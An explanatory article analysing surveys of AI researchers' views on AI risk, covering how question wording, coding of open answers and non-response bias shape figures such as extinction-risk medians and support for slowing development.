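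Someone with a real middle position can give a mixture of answers because some proposals are more drastic than others. Suppose a survey about AI covers safeguards, new regulation and a ban, in order of severity. A gradualist agrees to the safeguards and refuses the ban, which looks mixed in a simple count of "yes" and "no" answers. But this person accepts everything up to a certain level of severity and refuses everything beyond it. The practitioner with strong opposing views on licences and training data doesn't follow this pattern, because they accept a drastic measure on one issue and refuse a mild one on another. Telling these people apart requires each person's full set of answers, not just the percentages for each question.

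Published results suggest that some people in AI hold views that fit on a single scale from less to more restrictive, while others don't. The majorities that Dreksler and colleagues found against a ban and against never regulating fit on this scale, as does the 68% who wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place now. Other answers are harder to place. O'Donovan and colleagues found that two thirds of their researchers thought the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the effects, and that a majority wanted advanced models to be open source, which usually means that anyone can download and modify them. At least one in six must have agreed with both. Someone who favours both liability and giving powerful models to everybody is hard to describe as either more or less restrictive than average.

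The scientists in Bao's dissertation are also hard to place on a single scale from alarm to enthusiasm. On such a scale, scientists who expected more benefits would expect fewer risks, but their benefit ratings accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their risk ratings. Subtracting one rating from the other, or asking whether the benefits outweigh the risks, therefore combines two nearly unrelated opinions into one and loses information about both.

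Belief in AGI also spans the usual camps. O'Donovan and colleagues report that researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name extinction or the control of AI as their greatest worry (5% against 1%). If accelerationists and worried people sat at opposite ends of a scale, a group with more of one would be expected to have fewer of the other. The two views may belong to different people within the group, but all of them consider AGI inevitable, unlike their more relaxed colleagues.

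### One peak or two

A chart of practitioners' opinions should have one peak near the middle if most of them are moderates, and two peaks if the field has split into camps.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) seems at first to show two peaks. ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of extinction risk.) Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, work experience or publications in machine learning, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field concluded that the answers cluster into two worldviews. In one, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

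The clusters, however, were groups of beliefs rather than people. Field calculated correlations, which measure how far people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with another, and linked statements with a correlation of at least 0.25. Beliefs can be correlated without people falling into two camps. Height and arm length are strongly correlated, but most adults are somewhere in the middle rather than in a tall, long-armed group or a short, short-armed one. A correlation of 0.25 is also weak, with one answer accounting for about 6% of the variation in the other.

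The spread of the answers gives some information about how respondents were divided. On a five-point scale, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) would be 2 if half the respondents strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, and about 1.4 if the answers were spread evenly over all five options. For Field's nine statements it ranged from 1.03 to 1.32, which rules out a division between the two extremes. A milder split is still possible, because the standard deviation would be only 1 if half the respondents answered "agree" and half answered "disagree".

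Many respondents didn't fit neatly into either worldview. Field found that 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the danger is real but gets too much publicity could consistently agree with both. Field also found that 57% agreed that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own sake. Answers to that question had little connection with the other beliefs, so averaging them together would be a mistake.

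The number of peaks can also depend on who is in the sample. In Field's survey, safety researchers stood apart from everyone else on about seven statements, but that finding is based on at most ten safety researchers. With more of them, a small bump at the worried end of the chart could have become a second peak. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a later study based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, points to another possible division. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more doubtful than staff at frontier companies that it would lead to explosive growth. A chart that combined both groups might have two peaks even if each group had only one.

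The survey on subjective experience is the clearest example of opinion being distributed differently on different issues. When Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers whether governments should immediately regulate AI systems with subjective experience, 41% agreed and 40% disagreed, leaving less than a fifth in between or without an opinion. The same researchers were far from evenly divided about bans, and they largely agreed on what to avoid in the long run. A reporter could therefore truthfully describe them as united or as polarised, depending on the question.

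Their forecasts were scattered too. When asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2100, the researchers gave a median answer of 70%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. On a scale from 0 to 100, a distribution with a single peak can't have a standard deviation above about 33, and it comes close to that only if the peak is near one end. With a few hundred answers, the small excess could be chance. But the forecasts clearly did not cluster around a figure in the middle, so calling 70% a "typical" view would be misleading.

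### The moving midpoint

Any definition that puts moderates in the middle of current opinion is also weak because the middle moves. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers for the year by which machines will have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in 2016, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the December 2024 round, published in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A researcher who answered 2061 every time would have matched the combined answer in 2016 but been 19 years later than it in December 2024. The median estimate of extinction risk also rose from 5% to 10% between the last two rounds.

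Policy positions have also moved. In 2023, slowing down AI was a fringe demand in public debate, and its supporters could expect to be called extremists. By 2026, heads of AI companies were calling for it. Under a 2023 definition of a moderate as someone who wanted development to continue at full speed with sensible precautions, some of those executives would now count as radicals.

Researchers' own opinions may have shifted less than the public argument did. The 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 respondents (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) already found disagreement over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broad agreement that research on reducing risks deserved higher priority. In October 2026 nearly 40% of 103 AI researchers told Cybernews that development of the most advanced systems should slow down, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează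 asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A similar share, four in ten, opposed maximum speed in the 2024 University College London survey. However, wanting a slowdown is a stronger position, and the sample of 103 is too small and too different from the earlier ones to establish a trend.

The Cybernews results also suggest that some people who want to slow AI development are not pessimists. Of those researchers, 29% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be somewhat or extremely negative, so at least one in ten wanted slower development without expecting a bad outcome.

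To compare one year with another, a survey has to define moderates by what they believe and keep that wording fixed. It could, for example, define them as people who reject both a ban and a complete absence of rules. If it defines them as "the middle third of the field" instead, their share will stay at one third however alarmed or relaxed the field becomes.

Who counts as a moderate also depends on the community they are compared with. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) described how people who fear an AI takeover had moved their worst fears from perhaps a decade away to the next few years. Some had begun to speak of disaster within months, which the magazine called an outlier even in that community. The consensus there, that extreme risks were probably a few years off and by no means inevitable, is now the moderate position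 among safety researchers.

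## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict on how much the field fears extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. The survey's 2,778 respondents gave a median extinction-risk estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on which version of the question they received. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the University College London survey from summer 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the written answers named existential risk, which the team described as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.

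Writers can quote accurate figures from the first survey to argue that the field is alarmed, or from the second to argue that it is calm, because Grace's team asked about probabilities and the London team asked about priorities.

Imagine a researcher who takes both surveys. She thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity, probably decades from now, and she is nearly certain that fake videos will distort her country's next election. In the first survey she types "10" and joins the large group with high extinction-risk estimates. In the second she writes "fake videos" and joins the 97% who did not name existential risk. A colleague might put the risk at only 1% but still name it as his greatest worry, because it would kill everyone he knows.

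Another result from the London survey shows that counting only the people who name a risk as their top worry can greatly understate how many worry about it. Researchers also saw a list of possible negative effects of AI and could tick as many as they liked. Tech Brew reported that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news. Yet only 8.8% of the written answers mentioned misinformation, which still made it the third most common worry. Likewise, the 3.4% figure shows that few researchers put extinction first, but it doesn't measure how many worry about it.

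### Four ways to ask about catastrophe

Grace's team expected wording to matter, so they wrote several versions of many questions and randomly chose which version each respondent received. The groups should therefore hold similar opinions, and if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible.

Each respondent received one of three direct questions about extinction. Nearly all also answered a broader question. For this one, they assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

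| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that the long-run result is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

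Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three direct questions as mostly consistent, and all the medians are low but well above zero, but some of the answers contradict each other. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways combined. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a higher mean probability than those asked about AI advances in general, and their median was twice as high. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster seem more likely by helping people picture how it would happen.

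The 100-year deadline, however, made little difference. Respondents may think most of the danger falls within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

The broader question produced the lowest mean, even though largely the same people answered both kinds of question. Respondents had to divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes, which left less for the bad ones. Some may also think that humanity could lose power permanently without the result being extremely bad. On this question, 38% put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 51% on the question about loss of control. The range of 38% to 51% therefore comes from the wording, and a larger sample would not have narrowed it.

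Portfolio reported that the median extinction-risk estimate rose from 5% to 10% in the December 2024 round. The two medians are comparable only if they come from the same version of the question, since one version already had a median of 10% in 2023. Even then, the doubling could reflect a modest change of opinion. At least 41% of respondents gave 10% or more on each of the direct questions in 2023, so a shift by nine respondents in every hundred would have been enough to bring that share to half and the median to 10%.

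Wording had even larger effects on forecasts of when AI will overtake people. The combined forecast of 2047 was for machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When Grace's team asked about every *occupation* instead, the forecast was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The team also asked half the respondents how likely the task milestone was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half how many years it would take to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The first group put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. If moderates are people who expect human-level AI in the 2050s or later, their share depends heavily on which of these questions a survey includes.

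### Sorting 3,718 written answers

The London team had the opposite problem, because people could write whatever they liked and the researchers had to decide afterwards what each answer meant. They tried topic-modelling software, which groups similar texts automatically, but it didn't help. One researcher then sorted a tenth of the answers by hand into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned up to three to each of the 3,718 answers.

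Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges that coding the answers involved judgment, and argues in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team's knowledge of AI debates let it notice distinctions that software might miss. That is plausible, but O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how often two people coding the same answers separately would have agreed. Another team might have defined the categories differently and obtained a different percentage.

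The borders between codes matter a great deal for existential risk, because three related worries had their own codes. "Alignment and control", about keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, covered 4.0% of answers. "Advanced AI", about superintelligent or sentient systems, covered 2.0%, and "disempowerment" covered 1.0%. The direct questions in Grace's survey combined extinction with severe disempowerment, so the 3.4% for existential risk leaves out some people whose worry would have counted under Grace's wording.

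The four shares add up to 10.4%, but this may count some people more than once. An answer about an uncontrollable AI exterminating humanity, for example, could have been given two or three of these codes. The share of answers with at least one of the codes is between 4.0% and 10.4%. It is 4.0% if the other three codes appeared only on answers already coded "alignment and control", and 10.4% if no answer had more than one code.

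The published figures give some idea of where in that range the pooled share falls. The shares for all the codes add up to about 137%, so the average answer had nearly 1.4 codes, and many answers were counted more than once. But there was little overlap within one group of worries that the team pooled, which covered malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Their separate shares add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them, so double counting inflated the sum by only about two points. If the codes related to extinction overlapped equally little, the pooled share would be close to 10%. It could well be lower, since people who write about extinction are likely to mention loss of control too.

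Pooling therefore can't overturn the London team's main finding. Even at the upper limit, only about one researcher in ten put a worry of this kind first, about the same share as named malicious use alone (10.6%). Pooling does weaken the claim that only 3% have such worries. Karanam concedes that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

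The pooled answers also don't show how many researchers had extinction in mind. One answer under "advanced AI" was "I think the most interesting one is AGI." An example under "alignment and control" concerned people making high-stakes decisions with systems that might not share our interests, which could describe a bank's lending software. Someone afraid that terrorists will use AI to design a deadly virus would probably have been placed under "malicious use", which was not in the pool.

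In one survey, at least 38% of researchers gave a 10% chance or more to an extremely bad outcome. In the other, at most 10.4% put a worry from the pooled codes first. If opinions were the same in both surveys, at least about 28% of researchers would give an extremely bad outcome that much chance without putting one of those worries first, like the imagined researcher with the fake videos.

The October 2026 poll by Cybernews, a technology news site, shows a similar gap within a single sample. More than four in ten of its 103 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse, 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, and only 20.4% chose misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did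 not intend. So at least a fifth of the sample gave catastrophe a 10% chance or more but named something other than misalignment as the greatest risk. Some of them may have expected the catastrophe to come from misuse, or to come after the next ten years.

A much larger share of respondents chose misalignment here than named anything comparable in the London survey. Two years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but so may the question format. People choosing from a short list will consider an option even if it isn't the first thing they would have written in an empty box.

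### The dispute over the Expert Survey

O’Donovan and colleagues argue that the framing of Grace's survey makes its findings less valuable. In their view, the survey treated AI researchers as people with special knowledge of the future, and asking for a probability of extinction hid the researchers' uncertainty and did not let them describe risk in other ways. They also point out that the survey was run by an organisation that focuses on existential risk.

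Other researchers had made related complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that some required people to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the survey for omitting the main AI ethics conferences. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said some people in the field were uneasy about the influence of effective altruists, whose organisations had helped fund AI Impacts.

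The survey's results help to test two of these objections. Dietterich is right that the broader question required respondents to assume human-level AI, but they gave higher numbers on the three direct questions, which did not include that assumption. Van Erven's complaint fits the general question about "future AI advances", and answers were higher when Grace's team named a cause, loss of control. But naming a cause is much less detailed than describing a scenario step by step, and a detailed account might have struck some respondents as far-fetched.

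In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace responds to the charge that the survey steered people towards doom. She says that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before reading any mention of extinction. She also says that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular donor, and that much of the money pays respondents so that more of them reply. This reasonably answers the suspicion that donors bought a result. It doesn't explain why extinction received so many questions, but every team chooses topics it considers important. The London researchers, for example, criticise AI safety for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate ones, and they asked about training data, open source and the role of the public.

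An experiment by Karger and colleagues, discussed in both Grace's paper and her FAQ, poses a more serious challenge. They asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. If AI researchers reacted the same way, a 5% median would reflect how the question was asked more than what they believed.

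Grace doubts that they would. She argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% would type 0 or 1 into a box for percentages, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as an attempt to express a tiny number. She knows of only one study that has found the effect. Her first two points make it unlikely that most respondents secretly held minuscule estimates, but people may still have no firm number in mind and build one from cues on the page. Showing the lightning example to a random half of the respondents in a future round would test this.

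Grace, in turn, considers the London team's selection of researchers less transparent than her own and notes that the team left out a fifth of the completed surveys. The team says it kept only those with a ticked consent box. She also puts the London survey's response rate at 4%, against 15% for hers, though the London team calculates 7.6%.

The two teams are closer on priorities than the argument suggests. Grace's respondents also rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. In the FAQ, she writes that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about issues other than extinction. She also accepts that answers to the direct questions don't show how many people had literal extinction in mind and how many were thinking of severe disempowerment.

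They still disagree about whether the probabilities are worth collecting. AI Impacts treats them as rough guesses that still refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. For anyone counting moderates, this is the stronger position, because even a poor forecast can be good evidence of what the person who gave it believes, as long as that belief doesn't change with the wording of the question.

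### Faster, slower or stop

Questions about policy are just as sensitive to wording. All three surveys included one about the speed of AI development.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Slower | In between | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey, 2023 | The rate of global AI progress over five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity | 34.7% | 26.9% (current speed) | 38.4% |
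| University College London, 2024 | "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" | About 40% (disagree) | About 30% (neither) | 29% (agree) |
| Cybernews, 2026 | How the pace of developing the most advanced systems should change | 54.9% (slow down or suspend) | 25.5% (keep the current pace) | At most 19.6% |

The surveys grouped under the same column headings used very different wording, so the table's apparent trend of researchers turning against speed may be misleading. The London statement puts people who are happy with the current pace together with those who want a halt, while the Cybernews options separate them. If Cybernews had used the London wording, the people who wanted a slowdown or suspension would presumably have disagreed, and some or all of those content with the current pace might have too, so the share disagreeing could have been anywhere from about 55% to 80%.

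In the Expert Survey, Grace's team also told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. A researcher who opposes slowing down only because a rival company or country would pull ahead could choose "slower" under that condition. The team asked about AI progress as a whole, while Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems. Someone who wants medical AI to improve faster and the largest general models to improve more slowly could answer "faster" to the first question and "slow down" to the second.

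The Cybernews result also changes with how reporters group the answers. Playtech put "almost 40%" in its headline, counting only the 39.2% who wanted development to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) added the 15.7% who favoured a temporary suspension and reported that more than half wanted "slowing or stopping". The sum is correct, and both groups want slower development. But "stopping" is a strong word for a temporary suspension, and most people in the combined figure had chosen slowing down.

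Even the majority is uncertain, because the sample is so small. The usual margin of error for a percentage *p* in a random sample of *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.549 and *n* = 103, it is

1.96 × √(0.549 × 0.451 / 103) ≈ 0.096,

or about 10 points either way. The true share could be anything from 45% to 65%, and if five or six people had answered differently there would have been no majority to report. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Cybernews drew a random sample of the field, so the real uncertainty is larger.

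### Checking the wording behind a claim

A reader can catch many of these problems without any statistics. The easiest check is to put the original question back into the headline. Alliancy reported that nearly two thirds of the Cybernews respondents found a major AI risk within five years plausible. That claim is much weaker with the question's condition and vague scale restored. Respondents had judged how plausible it was that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity in that time, and 30.4% chose "very plausible" and 33.3% "somewhat plausible". "Somewhat plausible" could mean a 2% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another.

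It also helps to check what a question takes for granted. "What one thing most worries you about AI?" invites everyone to name a worry, and only 1.4% of the London respondents said that nothing worried them. Many of the others may have named a worry just to be polite, so the result doesn't show that almost all AI researchers are worried about AI.

Some questions have an alternative that hardly anyone would choose. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an AAAI result in which 77% of respondents put designing AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This doesn't establish that a large majority are moderates, because a keen accelerationist can believe that AGI has an excellent risk-benefit profile, and few people would say that they preferred an unacceptable one.

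The most demanding check is whether the claim still holds when the question is worded differently. If a moderate is someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%, then 62% of respondents to the Expert Survey were moderates on its broader question about extremely bad outcomes, compared with 49% on its question about losing control of AI.

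## Correcting for the people who do not respond

Most people invited to take these surveys never answered. About one author in seven responded to the 2023 Expert Survey, and the University College London team based its results on about one in 23. If the people who answer hold different views from those who don't, the result will be wrong even if the list of names and the wording of the questions are good. Statisticians call this error non-response bias.

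A larger sample doesn't correct for differences in response rates. Suppose half of 100,000 researchers are moderates, and 3% of the moderates answer a survey but 6% of the others do. The survey collects 1,500 answers from moderates and 3,000 from everyone else, so moderates appear to be a third of the field. Inviting a million researchers would bring in 45,000 answers, and moderates would still appear to be a third. The margin of error would shrink from 1.4 points to 0.4, but it accounts only for random variation between samples, and the result would still be about 17 points too low.

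*Big data, big problems* (2021) describes an analysis of US polls on COVID-19 vaccination that found two very large surveys were far more biased than a smaller, more traditional Axios–Ipsos poll.

### What counts as a response

A survey's response rate is the share of invited people who answer, but researchers can count both groups in several ways. For the Expert Survey, Grace and colleagues emailed 20,066 authors. 1,607 of the emails bounced, which left 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses.

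The London team invited 99,516 authors. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed the 4,260 who had also ticked the consent box. O'Donovan and colleagues calculate a response rate of 7.6% by dividing the number who started by the number invited. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which matches the number analysed divided by the number invited (4.3% before rounding).

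The 7.6% response rate follows a standard definition from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that counts partly completed questionnaires. But it includes 3,335 people whose answers had no effect on the results, so 4.3% is the better figure for judging possible bias in those results.

But AI Impacts' comparison of 4% with its own 15% is also unfair because the two figures count responses differently. The 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, while 14% reached the last question. The comparable London figure, for people who finished, is 5.3%, or about 5.8% if the same share of emails bounced as in the Expert Survey. Counted the same way, the Expert Survey's response rate was about two and a half times London's, rather than almost four times.

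Neither response rate is unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Bao and her co-authors got an 8% response rate from AI scientists.

### The worst case

The London team's 87%, the share who thought AI's benefits matched or exceeded its risks, is a poor measure of moderation but a useful example here. It is possible to calculate how far the non-respondents could move that figure without assuming anything about them. About 3,706 of the 4,260 respondents agreed, and 95,256 invited people are missing from the analysis. If none of the missing people agree, the share among everyone invited is

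3,706 / 99,516 ≈ 3.7%,

and if all of them agree, it is

(3,706 + 95,256) / 99,516 ≈ 99.4%.

The gap between the two limits always equals the share of people who are missing, here almost 96%. As with an incomplete sampling frame, answers from less than half of the people invited can never establish a majority by themselves, and no large survey of AI researchers gets answers from half of the people it invites.

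It is more useful to calculate how different the non-respondents would have to be for the majority to disappear. For half of the 99,516 people (49,758) to agree, at least 46,052 of the non-respondents, or about 48%, would have to agree. The majority disappears only if agreement among non-respondents is below that level, which is about 39 points lower than among respondents.

The Expert Survey had the higher response rate, but the same calculation shows that one of its majorities is easier to overturn than London's 87%. On its broader question about long-run outcomes, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. That would stop being a majority view if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents shared it, which is only nine points below the share among respondents.

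### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, showed that the difference between the average among people who answered and the average among everyone is

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

Here *f* is the share of people who responded, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of opinion in the whole group. For a yes-or-no opinion, σ is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the true share who hold the view, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when opinion is evenly split. The correlation between responding and holding the view is ρ (rho). It is zero if people with and without the view are equally likely to answer, and positive if people with the view are more likely to answer.

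Meng derived the formula by rearranging the definition of the error, so it needs no assumptions except that the recorded answers are correct. The number of answers appears in the formula only through *f*, so getting ten times as many answers from a population ten times as large leaves the error unchanged.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large political survey, the correlation between responding and saying one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005, which looks like nothing. But suppose that 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered with that correlation. The error would be

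0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 points, which is the typical error of a true random sample of only 400 people. The 2.3 million answers would be worth no more than those 400, yet their margin of error would be less than a tenth of a point. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on the 2024 election, adds that if ρ and *f* stay the same, the error measured against the usual margin grows with the square root of the number of answers. A survey with four times as many answers misses by twice as many margins of error.

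In the London survey, *f* is 4,260/99,516, or 0.043, and the square root comes to 4.73. Suppose opinion among the invited researchers was in fact evenly split. For 87% of respondents to agree, the error would have to be 37 points:

0.37 = ρ × 4.73 × 0.5, so ρ ≈ 0.16.

A correlation of 0.16 usually counts as weak, but here it means strong selection, so its small size doesn't show that the 87% is worthless. When few people respond, even extreme selection produces only a small correlation. If only researchers who agreed had answered, ρ would have been 0.21. At 0.16, 7.4% of the researchers who agreed took part and 1.1% of the rest did, so those who agreed were nearly seven times as likely to answer.

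That ratio is easier to judge than a correlation, and anyone can calculate it from a published result. If the population is evenly split, the ratio is the share of respondents who agreed divided by the share who didn't. For London, this is 87/13, or about 6.7. For the 57.8% result in the Expert Survey, it is 57.8/42.2, or about 1.4.

Interest in the subject could plausibly make one group 1.4 times as likely to answer as another. Making it nearly seven times as likely would take a much stronger cause, such as an invitation that obviously appealed to one side.

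The formula covers only the error caused by who took part. *Big data, big problems* criticises it for leaving out other sources of error, and Meng acknowledges that it doesn't apply when people misreport their views.

### Testing the Expert Survey's safeguards

Grace's team couldn't measure ρ, because that would require knowing the opinions of people who didn't respond. Instead, they tried to keep it small and checked for signs that it was large. They were mainly concerned that people who worry about AI might be keener to take part.

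The invitation described the survey as being about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so anyone who deleted it unread, or read only that description, wasn't reacting to questions about extinction. However, it also included links to earlier surveys and the names and affiliations of some of the team, including AI Impacts, which some researchers associate with worries about extinction. AI Impacts says that the linked pages don't emphasize risk. It also reports that varying the logos on the 2022 invitations made no consistent difference to the response rate, although Grace concedes that this wasn't a careful experiment. Even if a logo didn't change the response rate at all, it could still bias the sample by attracting some worried researchers and putting off an equal number of relaxed ones.

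People could also look at up to three pages of questions before they had to answer anything, and the third page mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked, or roughly 490 people, left without answering. AI Impacts argues that this leaves little scope for bias, and that many of them probably left before the third page. But if all 490 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would have reduced the share who put it at 5% or more from 57.8% to about 49%. That is very unlikely, since some of them must have left because they were busy, but it shows that a fairly small group could erase the majority.

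Payment is probably the best of the safeguards, because it gives even people who don't care about the subject a reason to take part. The team first offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered $50 to everyone for completing the survey, which took a median of 16 minutes. But $50 means less to a well-paid engineer than to a doctoral student, and people in industry were much less likely to respond.

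AI Impacts also points out that few people gave up once they had started. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still be 5% even if the 5% who left early and another 5% who skipped the direct question about extinction were the least worried people in the sample. This effectively rules out the idea that the median is as high as it is because less worried respondents abandoned the survey in disgust.

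AI Impacts goes further and argues that if few people quit the survey when they reached the questions about extinction, few can have declined to take it because they expected such questions. This is less convincing, because someone who is halfway through a survey and expecting $50 has a good reason to finish that someone who hasn't opened the email doesn't have.

### Comparing people who answered with people who didn't

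The team also looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as invited researchers in general. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people whose work had at least 1,000 citations, and 84% for people in Asia.

These gaps distort a result only if the missing group is large enough and has different opinions. Women made up about one in ten of the researchers, so if they responded at 66% of the normal rate, they would be about 7% of respondents. Even if women and men differed by 20 points on some question, restoring the missing women would move the total by less than one point. Industry and academic researchers both gave a median extinction-risk estimate of 5%, so adding more people from industry would probably not change the median. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave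 a higher median, 10%, which suggests that the shortage of people in Asia made the field look slightly less worried about extinction than it is.

Comparing the gender, employer and citations of respondents and non-respondents can't reveal bias caused by differences of opinion between people who match on those traits. Two men may work at the same company and have the same number of citations, but one answers the survey because he is worried about AI and the other ignores the email because he thinks the worry is silly.

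The team therefore also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have taken part because of an interest in it. The median extinction-risk estimate was 5% among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the same as for the whole sample, and 9% among those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal".

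Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the topic. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. Even if all of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, about 53% of the remaining respondents would still have done so, which means the majority doesn't depend on safety researchers.

Two tables in the paper's appendix contradict each other on how much the two groups differ. In one, 71% of the people who had thought a lot or a great deal gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. In the other, both groups have a median of 5% on the same question. The tables can't both be right, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, its median must be above 10% too.

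An unchanged median is also weaker evidence than it seems. If nearly eight in a hundred respondents to the broader question had lowered their answer from 5% to zero, the median would still have been 5%. And the check covers only people who took part. Researchers who had never thought about the subject but still answered may have been more open to it than equally uninformed colleagues who did not respond.

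The London team did less to prevent or measure this kind of bias. It didn't pay respondents and sent two reminders, while Grace's team sent at least four. Thirty percent of the people who started the London survey didn't finish it. O'Donovan and colleagues say that they "can assume some self-selection bias", because people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. They don't say whether this made the sample more positive or more negative about AI than the field, and either is possible. Enthusiasts may enjoy answering questions about AI, but researchers troubled by its social effects may be more willing to spend time on an unpaid survey about them.

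### Why people don't answer

One researcher who did not respond, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally doesn't reply when strangers email her asking for more work. That reason is unrelated to how dangerous she thinks AI is. If the same were true of all non-respondents, a low response rate would do little to bias the results. She also guessed that such surveys attract people who get less email or strongly want to be heard, and so more junior people. The low response from highly cited authors fits that guess.

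Dietterich, by contrast, declined because of how the questions treated risk. Refusals like his do bias the results, because they stem from the opinion the survey is meant to measure.

In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining their decision. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said one of their reasons was to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". AI Impacts says this might suggest that about 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though it doubts the share is that high.

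Twelve people are far too few for an estimate, but the 10% figure can still be used to test the survey result. Suppose that a tenth of non-respondents in 2023 stayed away for such reasons and all put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, while the other non-respondents thought like the people who answered. The share who put the chance at 5% or more would then fall from 57.8% to about 53%.

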